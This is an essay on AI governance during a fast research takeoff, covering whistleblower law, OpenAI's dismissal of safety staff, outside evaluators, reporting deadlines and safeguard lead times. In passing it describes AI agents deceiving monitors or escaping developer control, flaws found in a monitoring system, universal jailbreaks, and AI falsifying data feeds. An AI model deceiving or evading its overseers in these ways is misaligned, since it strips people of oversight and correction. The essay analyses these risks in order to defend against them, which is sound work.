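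Signing the open letter took little courage, because Dario Amodei also signed it and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter's effects are hard to separate from those of the breach OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. After the breach, Altman said that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter probably made it easier for executives and politicians to discuss slowing down, but it didn't commit any company to doing so.

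One person's resignation got more attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on 8 September that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for action, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little urgency among the leaders who controlled the agenda. The House had four working days left before the November election.

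On 12 September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported Amodei's own call for a slowdown. The timing suggests Coxon may have influenced him, but doesn't prove it. Coxon's warning was also general. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Someone who resigned over a specific secret model might get a faster response from officials, but would take a much greater legal risk by describing the model.

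### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

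OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Constantin, the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

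Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak says he followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. He has also said that the company told him, only orally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could see because of earlier recruiting work. She says she had asked IT to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about a model that is harder to monitor to The Information, a technology news site.

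The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages are a common privacy precaution, but they also prevent an employer from checking what someone shared. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. Even so, OpenAI handled the dismissals in a way that would discourage careful staff too. If colleagues can't tell what the offence was, their safest course is to stop talking to outsiders altogether. OpenAI could have reduced this effect by publishing the rule with examples, without releasing evidence about anyone.

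Outside help was also slow. The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer their questions. The deadline was 43 days after the news broke, almost half of a three-month window.

### What the law protects

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who | What they may report | Main gaps |
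|---|---|---|---|
| California, all employees | Employees under California law | Violations of the law, including SB 53 | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
| SB 53, "covered" employees | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial public danger from a catastrophic risk | Contractors, and reports to the press or outside researchers |
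| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nobody yet, because it is only a bill | Would cover legal violations, security lapses and neglected dangers | Everything, until Congress passes it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Dangers that break none of those laws |
| UK whistleblowing law | Employees and many other workers | Dangers to health or safety and breaches of legal duties, if disclosure is in the public interest | Going to the press, except under strict conditions |

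SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control (definition reproduced in Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025).

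Covered employees may report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix it, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets those who sue successfully recover their lawyers' fees.

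The law is much vaguer about who it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope ambiguous. A member of a safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who notices something strange in a training run might not. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. METR and Redwood Research aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients, even if the three researchers' account is entirely true.

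A company's own promises can partly fill these gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a framework therefore violates the law, and any California employee may report it. An engineer who can't show that a model might kill 50 people may easily show that the company ignored its own trigger. This is another reason to write precise triggers, though it also gives executives a reason to keep them vague.

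Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower monthly and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. With quarterly sharing, a report could wait about 45 days on average before the directors saw it. In the last 45 days of the 17.5-month case, software becomes more than five times as efficient.

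The federal bill would be broader, covering contractors and former employees and protecting reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee that day. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 organisations that support it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Existing federal law already protects people at publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report that the company is defrauding its shareholders.

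Under the EU's whistleblower directive, employees can report directly to the authorities, which have up to three months to give feedback, or six in some cases. The directive also protects employees who go public if an earlier report got no appropriate response in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The exception for danger could be very useful in a takeoff. However, the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, so a report about a purely internal model might not be protected. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which covers reports of dangers to health or safety even if no one has broken an AI rule.

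### How staff lose their bargaining power

The three researchers ended their letter by reminding colleagues that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan OpenAI's staff had used in the 2023 crisis, when they won by threatening to leave. The slogan would no longer be true if AI research were fully automated.

Employees' power to strike probably won't decline in proportion to the share of work that AI does. At Anthropic, AI systems led about a quarter of the research and development work in August, so a complete walkout would have stopped most of it. Even if AI could do 95% of the work, a walkout would still stop nearly everything if the remaining 5% included a step that every project needed, such as choosing what to train next. Staff might therefore keep much of their power until late in a takeoff and then lose it quickly.

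This supports the common reply that a few key people will remain hard to replace. But those few would be a less reliable check than a large workforce. Suppose each employee has an 80% chance of refusing to help with something reckless, and the company can carry on if at least 30% are willing. If 1,000 employees decided independently, the company would almost certainly have to stop, but with ten employees it would have about a 32% chance of being able to carry on. In practice people influence each other, which can make them braver, as it did in 2023. But a chief executive can try to persuade each of ten people individually, and can choose which ten to keep.

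Secrecy also reduces the number of people who know enough to object. If each informed employee has a 2% chance of alerting someone who can act, the chance that at least one does so is about 98% with 200 informed employees, 33% with 20, and 10% with five. The 2% figure is invented, and dangerous conduct would presumably raise it. But a company can easily shrink the group without anyone deciding to silence dissent, for example by restricting a valuable project to the people who need it.

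Unvested shares can also discourage employees from objecting. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, or become his to keep. An employee with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after one year. If a takeoff multiplied the share price by five, leaving then would cost $15 million. Someone who has already sold enough shares to retire can afford to resign, but that describes long-serving staff better than recent hires. Even a rich employee may hesitate to publish a warning that makes colleagues poorer.

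Norms that staff formed earlier could outlast some of these pressures. Hubinger and Marks spoke frankly about human extinction two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which suggests they didn't expect the company to punish them. At OpenAI, however, Korbak and colleagues feared that conduct the company had treated as normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. A habit of speaking up also can't help if employees no longer see the important decisions. Norms will probably last through the first months of a takeoff, but a company would be unwise to rely on them once only a handful of people direct the AI agents doing most of the work.

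### Secrets, leaks and internal access

More employees could object if the company told them what is going on, but telling them also makes theft more likely. If each person with access to a model's weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them during the takeoff, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 people and 2% with 20. A leak could give a rival or a hostile government a system that its own developer can barely control. It would be much harder to reverse than a missed warning about a model that hadn't yet done any damage.

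Even a leak meant to improve safety can backfire. The Information's story presented the monitoring problem as a public concern, but the three researchers say the story undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Executives who fear leaks also have a good excuse to tell their safety staff less.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by telling more employees about a model than it allows to access the weights. Perhaps 20 people need to handle the weights, but 200 could receive a short notice about each new internal model. The notice would cover what the model can do, who is using it for research and whether anyone has objected, but not its code or training methods. If the notice leaked, a rival might learn that automated research was working and invest more in it. If that risk seemed too great, the company could inform 50 people instead, but they should come from several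 departments and shouldn't all report to the same executive.

### Norms to set beforehand

The most urgent rule is about talking to outsiders. A company could list the organisations its safety staff may consult and the subjects they may discuss, and name a person who must decide unclear cases within a day. Staff would then know what was allowed, and the company could enforce the rule without seeming to have invented it afterwards. Former staff should be just as free to criticise the company, as long as they don't reveal genuine secrets.

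Dismissals need a second decision-maker. If executives suspect a member of the safety staff of leaking, they could suspend that person's access immediately and keep paying them, but a director from the emergency committee would have to approve the dismissal. This would protect the model weights without letting an executive remove a critic alone. Directors might approve every request, so they should have to hear from the employee before deciding and record their reasons.

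Staff should also be able to refuse a task on safety grounds without losing their job, and the company should tell the board about each refusal within two days. The board most needs to know when an AI agent takes over the task, because otherwise the refusal would have no effect. Some people will use the rule to avoid tedious work, but a few such refusals are a smaller problem than discovering late in a takeoff that nobody felt able to refuse.

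Resigning over safety should also cost employees less. The company could let shares keep vesting for a year after someone leaves with a written safety objection that an independent panel finds sincere. In the earlier example, these shares would be worth $1 million at the original price. An employee planning to leave anyway might invent an objection, so the panel would check whether the person had raised it internally before resigning. The company should put the shares in a separate fund, because executives could otherwise cancel the vesting during the dispute that led to the resignation.

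A drop in the number of concerns staff raise can be a sign of failure, and it is the easiest one to misread. If staff raised 40 concerns a quarter before research accelerated and raise two afterwards, the company may have become safer, but more likely people are too busy or too afraid to object. Other bad signs are safety staff leaving faster than their colleagues, most reports arriving anonymously, and executives being unable to name a decision that an objection changed. The board could also test whether employees object, as reviewers do with planted faults. A manager would propose something that plainly breaks the safety policy, such as switching off a monitor to meet a deadline, and a director would stop it before anyone carried it out. If ten engineers saw the proposal and none of them objected, the board would have found a problem that a staff survey would miss.

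## Letting outsiders see and act in time

A company with an alert board and outspoken staff would still be judging itself. Nearly everyone involved gains when its models improve, and they may overlook the same problems. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February assessment of automated research if it had seen only the company's own evidence. Months of public use helped reassure METR, but a model used only inside the company would have no public record.

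A company also can't make its competitors slow down. Suppose three developers would each accept a two-month pause if the other two did the same. None of them can arrange this alone, and competition law may make them nervous about even discussing it. A government could arrange the pause, but it would need to know how far along each company was.

Outsiders can learn this in five main ways, listed roughly from slowest to fastest: periodic reports, incident notices, a continuous feed of data, evaluators who work inside the company, and direct access to its internal models.

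### Reports and incident notices

California's SB 53 already requires some reporting on internal use. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same provisions. In the EU, developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The table largely follows *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which examined the rules as they stood in January 2026. The EU's incident deadlines come from Charnock and colleagues.

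| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | The same | None, but officials receive a high-level safety framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
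| Register of developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years | No, but developers must notify officials of models above a computing threshold |

Both states also require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. Developers must review the framework every year and publish material changes within 30 days. The summaries are quarterly by default, but SB 53 lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

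The deadlines for reporting incidents are short enough to be useful, but a takeoff does not by itself count as an incident. In California, a reportable incident is a catastrophe, a death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, or a case in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer whose model tripled the speed of research without misbehaving would not have to file a report.

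Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules, beginning with their scope. Both states expect a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean many users, long hours of use or heavy reliance on the results. A developer could spend weeks using its newest model for research and still call it testing.

The rules also assume that a model stays much the same between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March the system might be far more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. The EU's Code requires developers to update a report when a model's capabilities change materially, which suits a takeoff better than a fixed schedule does, but developers still decide which changes are material.

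Officials still can't ask about systems they have never heard of. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would first have to know whom to ask, and it would have no reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company. This is less of a problem with the few developers everyone already watches, but even then officials wouldn't know which model to ask about. New York's register has the same limit because it lists developers but not their internal models. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results and can't independently check them.

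### Whether the EU rules reach internal models

The AI Act was written mainly with products in mind, so its effect on internal use depends on interpretation. Matteo Pistillo, a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, has set out a reading that covers internal use, and Kwon and Casper reach much the same conclusion:

1. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, and the definition includes supplying a system for the company's own use.
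2. The Act excludes research and testing before a system enters service, but that exclusion ends once staff start using the system for real work.
3. It also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. This would protect a model made to study deception, but not an agent that helps build the next commercial model.
4. The Code's duties apply to models that a developer has placed on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory notes, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent is a model built into a system of tools, so it would count.

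This reading is plausible but untested. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product. However, it adds that models posing systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A company could also keep a system on American computers, let only American staff use it, and argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

Even if the company lost that argument, officials might not learn much. Kwon and Casper expect them to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the Code requires detailed model reports only for models on the market. But if the fourth step is right, an internal agent might also count as on the market, which is in tension with that expectation.

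### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues sort the disclosures they want from developers into four categories. The table gives one of their questions from each category and the main reason a company might not want to answer it.

| Category | Example question | Risk in answering |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in important areas? | Competitors learn about a coming model and speed up |
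| Usage | What kinds of task do the models do? | Competitors learn how the company works |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tried to make a model fool its monitors? | Attackers learn where the safeguards are weak |
| Governance | How will the company respond to worrying behaviour? | The company examines itself less closely, to avoid having to publish bad news |

They suggest that a company with little time should put four disclosures first: the behaviour it monitors and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. The gap between models would be the most useful of these in a takeoff, because it would grow as research accelerated. But an official watching for a takeoff would most want to know how fast the company is progressing. None of the four disclosures directly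 reports this, though a company could add it in one line.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That is reasonable if a company expects to deal with the same regulator in ten years, but much less so if it expects to have superhuman AI within six months.

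### The bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not closed these gaps. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from Transformer, compared three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would help with public products, but a company could avoid approval by keeping a model internal. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

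The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address a takeoff. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, slightly longer than the entire 17.5-month takeoff.

### A continuous feed

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. An AI company could send officials a few figures every day. The most useful would be the efficiency of its software, the capability score of its newest internal model, the share of research that AI leads, and the computing power used to develop future models.

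A company that already keeps a ledger of computing jobs and measures its own progress could produce this feed with little extra work. Officials could set an alert for, say, a doubling of the usual pace and call the company when it went off, so they wouldn't have to read the feed every morning.

The figures would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, so the company might reasonably refuse to send them in full. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalising sensitive data such as computing power. If the feed set efficiency at 100 on a starting date, officials would know from a later value of 200 that it had doubled, but not what had improved. Someone who stole the feed would still learn that the company was accelerating, which might push others to race, but not how to copy it.

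An executive could also leave a secret project out of the feed, and an AI system that had tampered with the company's records could falsify the feed too. To check the feed, officials would need to visit occasionally, compare the reported computing power with the electricity the chips use, and question staff without a manager present. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to provide such a feed.

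### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving an outside team nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and office space at Anthropic. Their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks.

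Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Evaluators with good access do find problems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities during a three-week exercise in the system OpenAI was using up to 21 July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

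An evaluator that works with several companies could also help with coordination. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 assessment in which all of those companies except Amazon let METR use their most capable internal models. A team with that access could tell a government that two other developers were within a month of the leader, without telling any developer how the others had got there. Companies justify carrying on by saying that their rivals are close behind, and the team could report whether that was true.

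METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration is the best test so far of how much an evaluator can learn. It found that the pace of progress had probably about doubled. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic offered data on both main stages of training, the computing power each area used, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. No current law would give a regulator as much. Brinsa adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

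The arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill throughout. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, so METR reached no conclusion and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic devotes to safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

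Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This is the main difference between such evaluators and bank examiners, whom a bank can't ask to leave. Embedded evaluators would be in a stronger position with a fixed-term contract, say two years, that the company could end early only with the board's consent and a public explanation.

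### What Anthropic withheld

For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers could see that benchmark scores were rising faster, but they couldn't see the estimates closest to S in the takeoff model or check what might slow the acceleration. Perhaps the most important finding in the assessment is that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

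Anthropic described narrower terms when it announced the embedded team in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can't veto publication and can require redactions only in preset categories, including customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better for the public, but a broad reading of "architecture" could still let Anthropic redact much of the evidence about algorithmic progress.

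Politicians have not obtained the redacted material either. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's findings and asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that she broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but she declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). She wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

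The company's reason is worth taking seriously. A rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, and which it expected next, could better decide where to spend its own money. If that made rivals faster, everyone would have less time to act, and Anthropic would lose the lead it says it might one day use to work on safety. A parliamentary committee is also poorly suited to hearing secrets, because it usually takes evidence in public.

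But the same reason would apply in every takeoff, and would get stronger as the takeoff went on. Evidence that a company has found a way to accelerate its research will usually help others do the same, so a company could always use this argument to withhold the evidence outsiders most need. The argument also doesn't distinguish competitors from other outsiders. A company could keep its methods from competitors and still show them to a few cleared officials in a locked room. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute on its models, but White did not suggest that the institute could check METR's evidence on the committee's behalf.

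A second reader is also useful because another competent team might reach a different answer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine them. Some results can also be published safely without the methods behind them. For example, a rival can't learn how to go faster from METR's published figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

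Secrecy from the public is therefore easier to defend than secrecy from every official. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Unlike Byrne's letter, a subpoena would have legal force. But a company could contest it in court for longer than a short takeoff would last, so an agreement to show the evidence to named officials would be more useful.

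### Giving rivals or governments the model itself

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company that starts using a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing companies. It is meant to reduce the incentive to automate AI research. If one company spends a billion dollars on a model that doubles the speed of research, and four competitors can use that model from the same day, all five work twice as fast and the company that paid gains no advantage over the others. Each company would rather have another build the model, so less money would go into such models.

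The rule would also let competitors' safety teams test a model that its developer might otherwise study alone, and it would make it hard for any company to build up a long secret lead. Regulators would mainly have to check that competitors were getting the same model as the developer's own staff, rather than decide whether the model was safe.

That check could be hard, because a developer might serve a weakened version or set a price nobody would pay. Developers would also still have an incentive to build good programming models, because customers pay a lot for them. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could keep automating research in secret.

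A bigger problem is that the rule would probably speed up the field in the short run, because companies that had fallen behind would have the leader's best research tool. If a takeoff had already begun, five companies could be accelerating instead of one, and a government trying to arrange a pause would have more companies to deal with. Thousands more people could also use a model with dangerous hacking skills. The proposal makes more sense as a way to discourage a race that hasn't started than as an emergency measure.

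Giving government testers access would avoid most of these problems while still letting outsiders examine the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have already given British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other flaws, and their findings helped strengthen the safeguards. Companies could extend this by giving testers an account on each new internal model before most staff get one. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use. Government testers could have examined the model during the same 24 hours, though a thorough assessment would take them much longer.

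### Who would learn on which day

The following timeline starts in month 9.7 of the 17.5-month case, when the pace of software progress has doubled. Day 0 is the first day on which a careful measurement would show it. It assumes that:

- the company's measurement team confirms the acceleration on day 14, and an outside evaluator starts work the same day
- the next quarterly summary is due on day 45
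- on day 50, agents deceive the company's monitors seriously enough to count as an incident, and the company finds out four days later
- the evaluator takes as long as METR did, 85 days from starting work to publishing
- New York's law is in force.

| Day | Who learns, and how | Software efficiency (day 0 = 1) | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Company staff, and embedded evaluators if someone tells them | 1.2 | Staff could pause the newest model's research that day; evaluators could only urge them to |
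| 45 | California officials, from the quarterly summary | 1.6 | Ask questions and alert the federal government |
| 57 | New York officials, from an incident report | 1.9 | Much the same |
| 69 | California officials, from an incident report at the latest permitted date | 2.2 | Much the same, but with evidence of harm or deception |
| 99 | Congress, competitors and the public, from the evaluator's report | 3.4 | Seek an emergency order or an agreement between companies |
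| 128 | A parliamentary committee, which learns that it can't see the evidence | 5.5 | Press its own government to act |
| 237 | No further notice | 128 | Ten doublings are complete |

The 29 days between the evaluator's report and the committee's refusal come from real events. Byrne wrote to Anthropic 22 days after METR published, and the company refused a week later. In the example, software efficiency rises by more than 60% during those 29 days.

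The row for day 45 is optimistic. The quarterly summary covers the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, so it might not mention the pace of research. If the company had filed its last summary on day 10, the next would arrive around day 100. Even an alarming summary would go to officials who can't order the company to stop. SB 53 lets them pass reports to the federal government but sets no deadline.

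The table has no row for when federal officials must learn of the acceleration, because none of these rules requires the company to tell them. In June they acted within two days of hearing about a risk from other companies. If California alerted them on day 46, they might still have more than six months to act. If they first read about it in the evaluator's report, they would have four and a half months. If the window were only three months long, that report would come out nine days after it closed.

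A company could shorten this delay without waiting for Congress. It could agree to let its embedded evaluators privately warn a named official within 24 hours, without further permission, if they believe the pace of research has doubled. The warning might reach the official on day 15, 84 days before the public report. The warning wouldn't need to describe any methods, so the company would have little reason to redact it.

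Such an agreement would produce some false alarms, and officials might overreact to a good model or use the information to favour a competitor. The company could reduce these risks by requiring two evaluators to agree and by naming officials in more than one agency. It should also let the evaluators warn the board when they warn the officials, so that directors don't first hear about the acceleration from the government.

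## Deciding how much to build in advance

A company could draft an agreement to warn officials in a few weeks, perhaps even after a takeoff had begun, but security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service takes years to build. A safeguard's lead time, L, is the time a company needs to get it working. If the window for action lasts W, a company that starts building at the onset can finish in time only if L is shorter than W.

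The real limit is tighter, because staff need time to notice the takeoff and agree on a response. Suppose the window is 12 months, noticing and deciding take four, and a reliable ledger of computing jobs takes six to build. The ledger would work for only the last two months. That could still help, because progress is fastest at the end. In the 17.5-month case, a safeguard that started working in month 12 would be in place for almost six of the ten doublings. But the safeguard couldn't undo anything that unsupervised models had already built into their successors.

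A company that starts building safeguards now can use the time left before a takeoff begins. But the people who build them can't do other work while they do, and some of their effort would be unnecessary if the takeoff turned out to be slow.

### What readiness is worth at each speed

A company can estimate the value of building now by working out, for each possible window, how much better things would go if it were ready than if it weren't. It then multiplies each difference by the probability of that window and adds up the results. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the method. The last three columns give the probabilities that people with different expectations might assign.

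| Window | Value added by readiness | Mixed expectations | Mostly slow | Mostly fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 12 months | 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 months | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Expected value** | | **3.05** | **2.25** | **3.90** |

With mixed expectations, the sum is 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.05.

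Building safeguards in advance adds little if the takeoff lasts 36 months, because the company could build most of them during the takeoff and public bodies would also have time to act. It adds the most if the takeoff lasts three months, which is too short to build much and usually too short for outsiders to act. It adds less again if the takeoff lasts two weeks, because people barely have time to use what they have built. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which the past century happens ten times as fast. In it, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At such speeds, the only useful safeguards are rules that operate without deliberation, such as an automatic halt.

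People who disagree a lot about speed can still agree on a fair amount of preparation. The probability of a 36-month window is six times as high in the "mostly slow" column as in the "mostly fast" column, but the expected values differ less, at 2.25 and 3.90. Any package of safeguards that costs 2 units is worth building on all three views. This is fortunate, because the disagreement may last. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports no consensus among experts on whether progress will accelerate or plateau, and warns that new data may not settle the matter.

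Other inputs could overturn the rise and fall:

- If an automatic halt worked so well that readiness was worth 10 units in a two-week window, the value would keep rising with speed. The "mostly fast" total would be 5.7.
- If public bodies did nothing even with 36 months to act, readiness might be worth 4 units in that window as well. All three totals would then be between 4 and 4.2, and speed would hardly matter.
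- If executives ignored the safeguards once a lot was at stake, readiness might be worth only 1 unit in a three-month window. The "mostly fast" total would fall by about half, to 1.9, and all three totals would be close to 2.

The last of these is the most worrying, because a company can't learn from its documents how its leaders will behave under that pressure.

### How long safeguards take to build

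Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. Rodriguez and Cox report that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about 25 months from now. A company that started a two-year project today would finish around then, with an even chance, by Kokotajlo's estimate, that full automation would come sooner.

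Some safeguards are much quicker to build than that. The lead times below are rough estimates, and a company with good records or willing partners could move faster.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Windows in which advance work helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Named people with stop authority, and rules for talking to outsiders | 2 to 6 weeks | 2 weeks, 3 months |
| Emergency board committee with delegated powers | 1 to 3 months | 2 weeks, 3 months |
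| Embedded evaluators who may warn officials | 2 to 6 months | 3 months, 12 months |
| Automatic halt tied to a trigger | 3 to 6 months, with testing | 2 weeks, 3 months |
| Ledger of computing jobs | 4 to 9 months | 3 months, 12 months |
| AI reviewers tested with planted faults | 4 to 9 months, then constant updating | 3 months, 12 months |
| Law with a working regulator | 2 to 4 years | 12 months, 36 months |
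| Security against foreign intelligence services | Over 2 years | All |
| Staff who are used to stopping work | Several years | All except perhaps 2 weeks |

The first two rows take little more than some lawyers' and directors' time, so a company should finish them now, whatever it expects. It should also start on security and on habits of stopping, because only the longest window, if any, would leave time to build them later. The middle rows are more of a gamble. They would be useful in windows of 3 to 12 months, but some of the work will go out of date as models change.

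AI might shorten these lead times. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour exercise in which three METR researchers pretended to have AI systems that could complete half of the well-specified tasks that take people 200 hours. Real systems at the time could complete half of the tasks that take people about 12 hours. Most participants estimated that they would work 3 to 5 times as fast, though Kwa warns that optimism could have inflated the figure. They were soon waiting for other people's feedback and for experiments to finish.

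Suppose a safeguard takes 24 months and AI makes the engineering four times as fast. If the whole job is engineering, the lead time falls to six months and the safeguard fits into a 12-month window. If half of the job is negotiating, hiring and waiting for approval, the lead time is still 15 months.

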